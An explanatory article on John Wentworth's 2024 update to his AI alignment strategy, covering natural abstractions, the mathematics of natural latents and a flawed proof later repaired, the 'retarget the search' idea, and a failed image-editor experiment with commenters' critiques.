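# John Wentworth's "The Plan – 2024 Update": natural latents, a failed test and lower odds

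## What is "The Plan", and what did the 2024 update change in it?

"The Plan – 2024 Update" is a short post on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published it on 31 December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates in public, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Around the end of every year since 2021, Wentworth has written a post that sets out his strategy, which he calls The Plan, and reports how the work went. In the later posts, "we" mostly means Wentworth and his daily collaborator, David Lorell.

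In the 2024 post, Wentworth reviews the year's projects, including an attempt at an image editor that he considers a mistake. He also explains why he studies image-generating networks instead of language models, what has changed in the strategy, and whether he thinks enough time remains. For the strategy itself, he refers readers to *The Plan − 2023 Version*, which he still considers a complete statement of it.

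### Concepts that come from the world

A mind, or an AI model that predicts anything complicated, describes the world in some set of concepts, called its ontology. The human one includes trees, cars and other people. A modern neural network's ontology is produced by training, not written in by people, and it sits among the network's millions or billions of numbers in a form that people can't simply read off. Interpretability research tries to read it. The strategy rests on Wentworth's view that many concepts are natural abstractions, which is why he thinks this research can succeed. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different minds would come to use because of how that part is structured.

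His standard example is a gas, which he explains most clearly in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Molecules bounce around in a box. An observer knows their velocities very well but not perfectly, and every collision multiplies the error. If it grew tenfold each time, an error in the fifteenth decimal place would reach the first after fourteen collisions, and a molecule of ordinary air collides billions of times a second. The observer's knowledge of particular molecules therefore soon stops helping to predict the gas. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful, because collisions don't change them. Given those, the best forecast is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the textbook formula for how velocities spread out in a gas at a given temperature. A human physicist, an alien and a superintelligence would all arrive at this forecast. To do better,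 they would need to know the exact starting state and have enough computing power to replay the whole history.

This argument is attractive because it depends almost entirely on the gas and hardly at all on the observer, but a gas is also the easy case. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that minds trained or evolved in the same environment end up with roughly the same concepts. This extends the argument to trees and people, for which no one has an equally clear account of which information chaos destroys and which it preserves. Wentworth's main mathematical result, the natural latent, is an attempt to state in general what makes a summary natural in this sense.

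### From reading concepts to setting a goal

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth describes his "median happy trajectory". The first step is to clear up the basic confusions about abstraction and agency (what it is for a system to have goals and act on them), far enough to do interpretability that works and keeps working on new systems. The next is to look through the AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target and "retarget the search". The remaining steps are an ellipsis and the word "Profit!", an old internet joke about plans that are missing their middle steps.

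The retargeting idea comes from an August 2022 post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Wentworth assumes that a capable AI will contain a general-purpose search process that takes in a goal and works out how to reach it, roughly as a car's navigation system finds a route to any address. He also assumes that the AI will have an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends. If both assumptions hold, the procedure is to find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the search's goal, much like entering a new address.

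Writing the goal in directly would remove what researchers call the inner alignment problem, a mismatch between the intended goal and the one that forms inside the system. Ordinary training leaves room for this mismatch because it rewards good behaviour without settling which goal forms. Choosing the right goal, the outer alignment problem, would remain. Wentworth would not want to try the method in its current form on a superintelligence, because a target that was not quite right could end in disaster. He adds that engineers would probably have to repeat the operation during training, while the search process was still half formed. They might also find no existing concept in the AI that matches the target, and have to compose it in the AI's own internal language.

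This makes it sound as though only a perfect target would do, and in *The Plan − 2023 Version* Wentworth argues otherwise. Let U score outcomes by what people really want, let V be the score that the AI maximises, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Say x is the best outcome by V and y the best by U. Then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε,

so people lose at most 2ε. A small error everywhere does little harm. The dangerous target is one that fits well in familiar cases and fails completely in others. Wentworth's illustration is the Soviet nail factory of the old story, whose planners counted nails and got heaps of useless tacks. A strong optimiser tends to find the cases where the fit fails, so the concept has to hold up there too.

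### Why abstraction comes first

Wentworth does not expect events to follow his median trajectory, so he treats plans as guesses about how things might go and works on "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that block many different plans at once. For example, he suggests that someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 would have done well to get fast at making prototypes and to find ways of seeing the fields and charges inside them, whichever design eventually worked. A bottleneck that blocks most of the plans one has thought of probably also blocks the plans one has missed. In alignment, he thinks this bottleneck is the lack of a good account of abstraction, and he argues this separately for several lines of work that otherwise have little in common.

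Interpretability is the most direct. Researchers had tried treating single neurons, directions in the space of a network's activity, or simple components of its weight matrices as the units that carry concepts. These units tend to be "polysemantic", meaning that each one responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth concludes that the researchers chose units that were easy to measure and that the right ones have to be discovered, whereas many people conclude that the networks are just messy. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". Researchers also have to identify what a unit stands for outside the network. An English label is not enough unless someone can check that the network's concept matches what a person understands by the label.

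The theory of agents runs into the same difficulty. A bacterium, for example, makes copies of itself. To find such things in a physical simulation, one would need a precise test for whether one clump of matter is a copy of another, allowing for small differences, and Wentworth thinks this is most of the problem. Similarly, someone who has planted a tree may want the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a concept in their head, and no general method exists for finding what such a concept refers to in the world.

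It can also be unclear what people want. Some people say for years that they love something that makes them miserable. An AI trained on their approval will supply more of it, and further rounds of feedback won't help, because nobody has noticed anything wrong. Clarifying what people want is a philosophical problem, and Wentworth guesses that 60 to 80 per cent of philosophy consists of working out exactly what we mean by intuitive concepts, which is again a question about abstraction.

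Wentworth hopes for a single "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside a trained or evolved system line up with the natural abstractions in its surroundings. With it, interpretability researchers would know which units to look for, and theorists of agency would have something to measure. But "abstraction" is a broad word, and it may come up everywhere because it covers many different obstacles instead of one. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* suspects so, and compares the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for the formula for a strong economy. The three lines of work do share a need, but it is so far only a hope that one theory could meet it.

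### How the strategy changed from 2021 to 2024

The first post in the series, *The Plan*, had two working steps. Wentworth would sort out confusions about agency, and then somebody would do "ambitious value learning", which means building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. He chose that target because it was the best outcome available. Abstraction was already the plan's main foundation.

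By the end of 2022, Wentworth had stopped treating values as the first thing to aim at. Part of the reason was corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts correction from the people in charge of it. He had doubted that this was a coherent idea. Then Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, argued in conversation, as Wentworth understood it, that people value corrigibility, so anyone who wants to express human values mathematically must also solve the mathematics of corrigibility. Wentworth also came across an older suggestion of Yudkowsky's that corrigibility might have a simple core, roughly how an AI that knew it was prone to error would want an AI it built to behave. This did not fully convince him, but he began to treat which targets an AI's internal concepts can express (values, corrigibility, "do what I mean", imitation of humans) as an empirical question.

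Wentworth's daily research hardly changed, since each of these targets needs an account of abstraction. He took this as a sign that the robust-bottleneck method was working. It does support the method, but only mildly, because he judged both the bottleneck and the targets himself.

The 2023 version restated the whole strategy and put retargeting in the opening lines. It also revised one part of the 2021 roadmap. Wentworth had expected to get most of the way by proving "selection theorems", results about which internal structures training and evolution tend to produce. By 2023 he thought singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning systems settle on solutions, gave the better picture, and that the people already working on it were headed in the right direction.

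In 2024 Wentworth kept the technical plan but changed his view of who would do the work. In *The Plan* he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions within about six months, after which engineers would apply them to interpretability while he moved on to other things. Three years later he had largely given up on the field settling into a shared approach, and had lowered his odds of success accordingly. He and Lorell now assumed that they would do more of the work themselves, with help from fewer people on narrower projects. He had already written in 2022 that a real plan may count on other people only for what they will predictably do anyway, and by 2024 he predicted that they would do less.

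Wentworth and Lorell also worked on agents during the year. They wrote up a toy coherence theorem, which Wentworth thinks is the best current illustration of how such theorems should work. Coherence theorems say when an agent's choices are consistent enough to describe it as pursuing a single goal. They also proposed a notion of corrigibility that connects it with being a good tool. Finally, they put together a model of an agent that Wentworth writes resolved his most pressing confusions about the "type signature" of human values, a programming term for what sort of thing a value is and what it applies to. This counts as progress because the plan's first step is to become less confused, but Wentworth's being less confused doesn't show that the model is right.

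### Can anyone retarget a mind?

The final step of the strategy has drawn the sharpest criticism. In the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, which keeps the same route, one commenter grants that natural abstractions exist but argues that the concepts we care about most are exceptions. Energy is a good summary of a gas for any observer, but love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts only for creatures built the way humans are. The commenter's harder objection is that how people revise their values as they learn and reflect also depends on how they are built, so an AI given today's concept of love would not develop it as people would. The AI would have to be aimed at an indirect description instead, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. An AI is unlikely to pick up that concept unprompted,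 and even if somebody taught it the concept, the commenter finds it hard to see how to point a search process at it.

The part about love and humour looks like the weaker half. A biologist can have a good concept of echolocation without being a bat, and an AI that has to predict people has reason to model love whether or not it loves anyone. Another commenter separates having a concept from being able to point at it, and notes that a good outcome depends on pointing at the concept, while a human-like architecture would help only with having it. Wentworth's 2022 shift helps him somewhat here. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* he guesses that an AI could express "user intention" more easily than "human values". If user intention is the target, people would still be the ones to work out how values ought to develop, at least for a while.

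One commenter raises a different objection, which would stand even if the AI had all the right concepts. The commenter writes that human values are spread over drives, habits, principles and a sense of what things are for, and that changing them to something precise and new would be about as hard as writing a new mind. The commenter expects the first AI of general human ability to be just as untidy.

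The reply to this starts from introspection. People can plan for goals they do not hold, and those plans are not much worse than the ones they make for their own goals. So the planning machinery must accept goals from outside, at least over short stretches. Problem-solvers also break large problems into smaller ones, constantly redirecting the same machinery to new subgoals, and someone who could edit that process might be able to use it to set the goal. Wentworth has made a similar case from the variety of tasks people do at work. He adds that he would fix only the outermost goal and leave the search free to set its own subgoals.

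The objector accepts that this could work for about ten minutes but doubts that it could work for a lifetime. The objector's example is a clever person alone on an island for fifty years, with plenty of supplies, whom one small edit at the start is supposed to keep working on a single open problem in number theory for much of that time. Sooner or later the person will ask why they are bothering, and removing their ability to ask would damage the open-ended questioning that a hard problem requires. You could plant a false memory of a promised reward, but if you can make the promise convincing, you could probably just offer the reward. After some hours of thought, the objector became slightly more hopeful about well-defined research problems, if losing around nine-tenths of the person's effort was acceptable. Human values seemed harder, because the edit would have to survive everything the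 AI later turned into.

If the objector is right about people, one of Wentworth's reassurances is weaker. He allows in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that AI systems may turn out to have no retargetable search, and suggests that such systems might not be very dangerous anyway. But the islander can plan toward almost any goal for an afternoon and still has no slot for an ultimate goal. An AI built that way could be highly capable, and retargeting it would fail because it would have no such slot to overwrite.

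## What is a natural latent, and which problem did it solve?

The argument about the gas holds only approximately. Given the temperature and pressure, two distant chunks are very nearly independent, and measuring either one gives very nearly the same temperature. Wentworth writes in the 2024 post that the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics was that it handled approximation badly, and that natural latents "basically solved" this. The 2023 version of *The Plan* lists two smaller gains: the new results don't require infinitely large systems, and they don't require starting with a graphical model, a diagram of which variables directly influence which.

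### Two conditions

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that is used in a model to explain observations. The conditions that make one "natural" go back to *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), a post by Wentworth and Lorell. Their formal paper *Natural Latents* (September 2025) states these conditions for observed parts of the world, here X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ (lambda).

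The mediation condition is that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Λ contains all the information that the two parts share, so someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.

The redundancy condition is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each i.

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a toss that comes up heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.47 bits. H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁, and ε is the error allowed.

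The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the error in mediation. It is the average number of extra bits needed to describe data from one distribution using a code designed for another. Here it compares the true distribution with one in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Both errors are therefore in bits, and the new mathematics handles approximation by adding them up in the course of a proof.

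Suppose two people each hold a postcard from the same print run, and the cards differ only in random smudges. The picture is an exact natural latent because either card shows it and, once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one card from the smudges on the other. In every exact case, the two parts satisfy a strict constraint (here, the cards never show different pictures) and are otherwise independent. Real systems seldom satisfy such strict constraints, so the natural latents of interest are nearly always approximate.

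### Why natural latents translate

The central theorem is called "Mediator Determines Redund", where a "redund" is a variable that satisfies the redundancy condition. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redund over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′. To see why, fix the value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, yet each of them still reveals Λ′. Two independent quantities can't be relied on to give the same answer unless the answer was already settled, so Λ must have settled it. With errors included, the theorem reads

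H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy).

A separate post, *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, gives a shorter algebraic proof.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so by the theorem, every other mediator determines it and it determines every other redund. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redund. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they can differ only in labelling, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

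The paper applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Alice knows only that Bob's latent is a mediator. She wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of his, whichever one he uses. The theorem provides that guarantee if her latent is natural.

She can't get it any other way. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, which is allowed because fixing X₁ leaves nothing for X₂ to be correlated with. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent would have to be a function of X₂ as well. A latent that can be computed from either part alone is a redund by definition.

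This version of Bob also shows how weak the guarantee is. If X₁ is a chunk of gas, he has a record of its molecules and no concept of temperature. Under the theorem, Alice's temperature is still translatable into his terms, because someone could calculate it from his record. A reviewer of the 2023 post raises the same concern about a mind with so much computing power that it replaces "tree" with a complete catalogue of kinds of tree. The theorems would still hold, but the concept might not be stored anywhere easy to reach. The reviewer thinks this is fine for communication but less good for interpretability. It is a particular problem for retargeting, because engineers need to find the concept and point to it.

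### Two worked examples

In the paper's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails won), and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median of the first batch is nearly a redund, because the second batch almost always has the same winner, except when the coin is very close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in doubt for about 6 per cent of the possible coins, and for those the uncertainty is about one bit. That suggests an error of roughly 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within twice that, about 0.12 bits.

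Carol's median is not a natural latent. The batches remain strongly related even if we know that most flips were heads, since a batch with 900 heads predicts another with about 900. One batch carries about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and a second adds about half a bit, because twice the data narrows the estimate by a factor of √2. Longer batches don't shrink this half-bit error. Wentworth and Lorell use the bias of a die as a standard example of an approximate natural latent, which is fair if the error is compared with all the information the bias carries.

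The observed total of heads can't replace the unknown bias, because anyone who knows the total and the first batch can find the number of heads in the second by subtraction, so the batches are no longer independent. The little uncertainty that remains in the bias keeps them independent. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives a version of this with a die and warns that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this point.

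Some variables have no good natural latent. For example, suppose two fair bits, X₁ and X₂, agree 90 per cent of the time. A constant latent is trivially redundant, but it explains none of the connection between the bits, so it fails mediation by 0.53 bits. Using X₁ as the latent gives perfect mediation, but X₂ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Each bit holds only one bit of information, so neither candidate is close to natural. Two single flips of a coin with unknown bias also have no good natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias.

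### The extensions of 2024

In June 2024 Wentworth and Lorell published a counterexample to a result they would have liked to prove, that two agents with almost the same predictions have natural latents that carry almost the same information. Mixing a tiny share of another distribution into an agent's predictions can change its natural latents considerably while the KL divergence stays small. In August they partly remedied this by proving that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture is also natural over each distribution in it.

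This limits the claim that natural latents solved the problem of approximation. They handle error in the two conditions well, but differences between agents less well. The 2025 paper still assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about X₁ and X₂, which a person and an AI never will.

Also that summer, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) showed how to construct a latent from the distribution of the observations, and Wentworth and Lorell sketched a theory of semantics in which words refer to natural latents. Their motivation was that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have picked out most of the possible meanings before hearing it.

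They then worked out a version for Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every computable explanation of their data and favour the short ones. Wentworth had wanted one for years, and he and Lorell also applied it to semantics. The 2025 update to *The Plan* lists it among the tools for identifying which things belong in the same cluster.

### The proof that failed

The 2023 post used a weaker redundancy condition than the paper. It required that after seeing either part, you would learn nothing more about Λ from the other, but neither part had to determine Λ's value. This allows Λ to include irrelevant noise. A coin's bias meets the condition, but so does the bias combined with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future day. Wentworth and Lorell call these latents "stochastic". They introduced the stricter kind in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024).

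Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with an error not much larger. A commenter illustrates the idea with a bathroom. The temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples, but seeing either one doesn't tell you the exact temperature. The deterministic latent would be coarser, roughly whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. The example works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures. A proof would let researchers search data for stochastic latents, which are easier to test for, and then use the deterministic ones, which have cleaner properties. In April 2025 they offered a reward for a proof in *$500 Bounty Problem*.

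That August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists". They expected nearly all their later work to build on it. The proof depended on a result from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) about replacing Λ with a new value drawn using X₂ alone. If Λ was nearly redundant, the new latent should be too, with an error at most nine times as large.

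The argument shrinks all the errors towards zero and then uses an approximation that works when the ratio between the probabilities two distributions give each outcome is close to 1. But shrinking the errors doesn't ensure this. If one distribution gives an outcome probability zp and the other gives it zq, both probabilities approach zero as z shrinks, while the ratio between them stays at q/p.

The researchers Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen noticed this after about twenty hours of work to learn the proofs and improve the bound. They had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they found others in which it grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical searches and had put them down to rounding error. Within days they wrote that they were more than 80 per cent confident of a fatal flaw in "a pretty big chunk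 of our theory".

The problem turned out to affect fewer results than it first seemed to. The theorems in the September 2025 paper don't use resampling, so Mediator Determines Redund, the results about smallest and largest latents, and the translation theorem all stand. The 2023 post does resample, but it draws the new latent using both parts together, so the new latent has the same relation to them as the old one.

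To replace the broken step, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that errors "chain": if you force a distribution to satisfy one condition exactly and then another, the total error should be no more than a fixed multiple of the errors from imposing each condition separately. Lorell's numerical tests refuted the general version, but he and Wentworth proved the version for the two redundancy conditions. On 31 October 2025 Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which shows that the resampling step works if error is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL. Under this measure, no error after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. Nearly all the earlier results used KL, so it remained an open question which measure was the right one.

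Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, tried to prove the original conjecture directly and failed, but they got most of the way to a proof for two fair bits. In their numerical searches, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

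Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell (2026) published a proof in *Redux*, written with language models and checked by the proof assistant Lean. It shows that for any two observed variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Commenters cut the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one extended the result to any number of variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. Another, who had already written the conjecture in Lean independently, confirmed that the proof covers that version too.

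So the conjecture is true, but a factor of 96 is too large to be much use yet. Guaranteeing a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits would require a stochastic latent with an error of about 0.001 bits. In the example with two fair bits, suppose each bit copies a hidden bit with a 5.3 per cent chance of error. The hidden bit is then an exact mediator with a total redundancy error of 0.34 bits. Using X₁ as the latent gives an error of 0.47 bits, only 1.4 times as much, and a comment under *Redux* shows that no deterministic latent can do better. The true constant is at least 1.948, according to another comment, and Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5.

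The proof also explains very little so far. Lorell did not write it out in prose, calling it unfit for "even impolite human company", and he had not studied closely how it works. One commenter who helped extend it doubts that the problem matters much to wider research on natural abstraction.

### How much of a concept does this capture?

Before natural latents appeared, Nate Soares, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed Wentworth's research. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem, but found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming whenever I look closely". That judgement can't be applied directly to the later theorems, which are short and have explicit assumptions and error bounds that can be checked by hand. The theorems also give formal support to a familiar idea. A former scientist who commented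 on the 2023 post had never worried that an AI's physics would lack temperature or pressure, but was glad to have a uniqueness proof.

The theorems may not be about concepts in the ordinary sense. A commenter on the 2025 update to *The Plan* calls the theory "overly simplistic and probably basically useless" and compares Wentworth to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general principle. The commenter objects that natural latents lump together different kinds of things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree", which linguists who study meaning separate from the start. The mathematics does treat them alike. For a particular tree, X₁ and X₂ might be the same tree at two times, and for the category they might be two different trees. "Useless" seems too strong, since finding one condition that covers both cases could be a discovery, but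 the condition doesn't explain how the cases differ.

Whether data has a natural latent also depends on how someone divides it into X₁ and X₂. The same die rolls can have a reasonable natural latent when X₁ and X₂ are blocks of 500 rolls, which give a good deal of information about the die's bias, but none when they are single rolls, which give almost no information about it. The reviewer of the 2023 post notes that Wentworth's posts don't make clear how to separate such parts out of a general stream of data. One commenter suggests that we can mostly separate them by their location in space and time, because sensors and limbs are always in some particular place. That sounds right for gases but is less obvious for something like a debt or a promise.

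Wentworth and Lorell claim less for the theory than their critics sometimes assume. The 2025 paper presents it as a "mathematical foothold", and the 2025 update calls it arguably the only rigorous foothold so far on the core problem, with more work left to do. Natural latents identify which information has to be passed around, but show little about how to represent it. They may show that pressure, volume and temperature belong in the laws of a gas, but not what the laws are or how to find them efficiently from the behaviour of the molecules.

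Wentworth also asks why nearly every technical drawing, from circuit diagrams to dependency graphs, consists of boxes joined by lines, and whether one can prove that high-level descriptions must take this form. A commenter suspects that people draw diagrams only of what they can follow, because they can't keep track of many interacting causes. For example, nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C. If this is right, some of the structure in human concepts comes from the limits of human minds, and an AI with different limits might not share it.

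The last problem on the list is how to get from a summary back to the details. A natural latent may capture everything about a small region that matters far away, but that isn't enough to generate a realistic example of the region. That would first require generating a realistic boundary for it, which Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to do either.

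## What happened when the theory was tried on real systems?

A method for finding natural latents in real data would be useful long before anyone filled those gaps, and Wentworth hoped to turn one into a product. From the start, he expected most of the work on abstraction to go into closing the theory-practice gap, that is, making a correct theory useful on real systems. In *The Plan* he compares this with semiconductors, which people first understood decently because of failed attempts to build amplifiers. After the first field-effect transistor worked, other devices came much more easily.

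### A product as an experiment

People would test the theory by using the product. They would find an editing tool natural to use if it changed what they see as distinct things in a picture, and would notice if it worked with the wrong concepts. In the 2024 post, Wentworth calls this an "empirical engine" for improving the theory.

The product was also meant to get the research into the companies that build advanced AI. In the comments on *The Plan − 2023 Version*, a reader asks whether Wentworth would take the labs a list of suggestions. Wentworth replies that if the work went unexpectedly well, he and Lorell would release a product that controls an image generator or a language model by changing its internals directly. It would work far better than prompting, and the labs would "desperately play catch-up", either by offering to buy it or by reverse-engineering it. He expected wide adoption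 within weeks if he published the methods. He reasons that poor alignment already limits a network's value, so anyone who did alignment much better would have a very big market.

That may be true of the part of alignment that customers can see. Someone using an image editor can tell that it moved the wrong head, but not whether the method would still work on a far more capable system, which retargeting depends on. Wentworth warns in *The Plan* that no amount of testing changes to a website will make a company profitable if the company is measuring the wrong thing. Good sales would have been decent evidence about concepts in pictures, but much weaker evidence about safety.

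### The image editor

In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell started work on a Stable Diffusion network, a standard kind of image generator. Such a network turns random noise into a picture, and some of its internal numbers determine details such as where a person's head goes. They wanted to find natural latents inside the network and let users edit them. A head's position is a plausible candidate, since you can roughly work it out from the neck or from the shadow on the wall. Other people had built editors that change a network's internals, but Wentworth hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better, so that users would seem to be changing the things in the picture directly.

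Wentworth and Lorell tried to "speedrun" the theory-practice gap. Getting even a correct theory to work normally takes many rounds of trial and new ideas, and they tried to skip this by doing the easiest and hackiest thing at every turn. They thought this might work but probably wouldn't, in which case they would at least get useful feedback.

After three to four months, Wentworth and Lorell's editor did not work very well, and they had learned little from it. They now consider the project "a pretty major mistake", more for the lack of feedback than for the poor result. Taking a shortcut at every step probably contributed to the lack of feedback, because when a theory fails under those conditions, you can't tell whether the theory or one of the shortcuts is to blame.

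An older experiment of Wentworth's also failed, but he learned something more specific from it than from the image editor. He took a set of equations that describe how the bacterium *E. coli* steers towards food and searched them for an embedded probabilistic model, as a toy version of finding an agent's beliefs inside a physical system. The answer was extremely unstable numerically, because far too many different models fitted. He concluded that his definition had left out constraints that people rely on when they see something as an agent. One of these, he thought, was probably that an agent's model should correspond to things in its surroundings.

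A commenter on the 2024 post asks how the result compares with an earlier image experiment that Wentworth had said "worked quite well". Wentworth answers that the earlier experiment used a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and that it succeeded to about the same degree. He and Lorell had since set a higher standard. With the digits, he had been content to move anything in any natural way at all, but now they wanted to do things like moving one person's head. Getting similar results from a much bigger network may count as some progress. But the work on natural latents took place between the two experiments, and it made no difference that he could point to.

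### Fluids, and a warning from 2022

Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks of 2024 on fluid mechanics. A weather simulation can't track every small eddy, so people choose summary quantities to represent the eddies and write separate code for each scale. A method that used natural latents to find those quantities automatically would largely solve the problem of multiscale simulation. Wentworth writes that an ideal version would make all of today's fluid simulators "completely obsolete".

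The attempt produced nothing notable in several weeks, but that is very little time for such a large problem, so the result hardly counts against the theory. A simulator also needs laws and a way to recover the details, and natural latents don't yet provide either. The theory might therefore pick the right variables for a fluid and still leave most of the simulator unbuilt.

*The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) reports that the efficient algorithms Wentworth had hoped for by mid-2022 "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but neither attempt really worked. The digit network did work, but he never wrote it up. He was behind schedule partly because he had said yes to almost every conference and workshop and had spent a lot of time training other researchers. He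 also thought the few experiments he had run were enough for the moment. An experiment takes days or a couple of weeks and theory takes much longer, so he was usually waiting for theory.

In the same post, he writes that theory was going considerably faster than he had expected and practice mildly slower. He calls this a potential red flag for a theory losing touch with reality, but says he was not too worried yet.

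A commenter quotes this back to Wentworth under the 2024 post, suspecting that much of the difficulty is getting any good results on deep learning, and that more theorems about other settings don't help much with that. Wentworth answers that moving from theory to real systems has been about as hard as he expected. He worries more that findings about today's networks won't apply to future ones. For example, if language models give way to systems that in effect simulate a whole society of people talking to each other, the connection between the words and what the system does in the world would change a lot, and correct findings about the older models might no longer matter.

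This is a good reason to gather evidence outside today's networks, but in 2024 he had little of that either. Another commenter suggests looking in computational biology and artificial life, which study how organised wholes arise from simple parts and may already have crossed the gap. Wentworth agrees that biology is one of the main places where his tools should apply, but he thinks these fields have hardly any theory for him to borrow and that artificial life is mostly "running various cool simulations". His best example of real theory in biology is Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, which helped persuade him that evolved systems are full of structure people can understand, though he finds most of its specifics too narrow for his purposes.

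### Images or language?

Wentworth and Lorell deliberately chose an image generator, and the 2024 post calls the field's focus on language models a mistake. Wentworth explains in the comments that he cares about physical things, such as trees and humans, and about patterns in text or pixels only for what they reveal about those things. He also thinks pixels have a simpler relation to the physical world than words do. If a researcher finds a statistical link between "human" and "dog" inside a language model, working out what it implies about actual humans and dogs is complicated. In an image generator, a link between the human and the dog in a picture shows fairly directly where dogs tend to be when people are around. Before researchers can study dogs in an image generator, they also have to understand many of the simpler patterns that make up a dog.

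Several commenters dispute the premise about pixels. One points out that an image is a grid of colours showing a three-dimensional scene from a single angle, whereas text is clean and maps easily onto concepts people already have. People reason with thoughts like "that is a chair", and in text someone has already recognised the chair. But Wentworth wants to find out how a mind gets from raw data to "chair", and a language model receives the word ready-made.

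The premise is less convincing for concepts that don't show in a picture. A commenter on the 2023 version gives the example of "contamination", which is bad by definition, so nobody says that a delicious pinch of salt contaminated the French fries. Calling someone a "guest" also places them in a familiar kind of situation. Wentworth replies that a theory of meaning could handle such words by referring to the speaker's goals and the context. Even so, an image generator has little reason to learn these concepts, or to learn "user intention", which he considers one of the more promising targets for retargeting.

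Another commenter questions whether caring about the physical world should decide what to study now. Researchers are still asking why networks become modular, or what training by small steps prevents them from learning, and the commenter thinks the answers are probably much the same for images and text. An invented domain might mislead researchers, but both images and the internet reflect the structure of the real world. Wentworth replies that he cares whether AI kills all the physical humans, not whether something somewhere writes the words. When the commenter says that interpretability is nowhere near such questions, Wentworth agrees and largely blames the focus on language models. The commenter accepts that language models suit Wentworth's purpose less well. So Wentworth's own choice looks reasonable, but it is much harder to defend the claim that most other researchers should make the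 same one.

Another commenter says interpretability researchers report that more techniques work on bigger and smarter language models, perhaps because these models have more orderly representations. Others doubt this. One would bet weakly that larger models are harder to interpret, and another thinks the methods work best in a middle range, from about GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) up to the point where concepts become too numerous and too fine-grained.

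### Were neurons the right units after all?

Wentworth had listed single neurons among the units that researchers chose because they were easy to measure. By 2024 the popular alternative was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first network's activity using a few features from a large dictionary. When a commenter asked about this approach in 2023, Wentworth replied that it might be basically right, but he wanted to know which things in the world the features stood for. A year later he wrote that sparse features are a common pattern in our environment, but probably far from the only one.

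Since then several groups have gone back to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each word or word fragment separately, give as sparse a description as the autoencoders do. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He had helped establish the older view that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, but he now thinks the field, himself included, misread the evidence.

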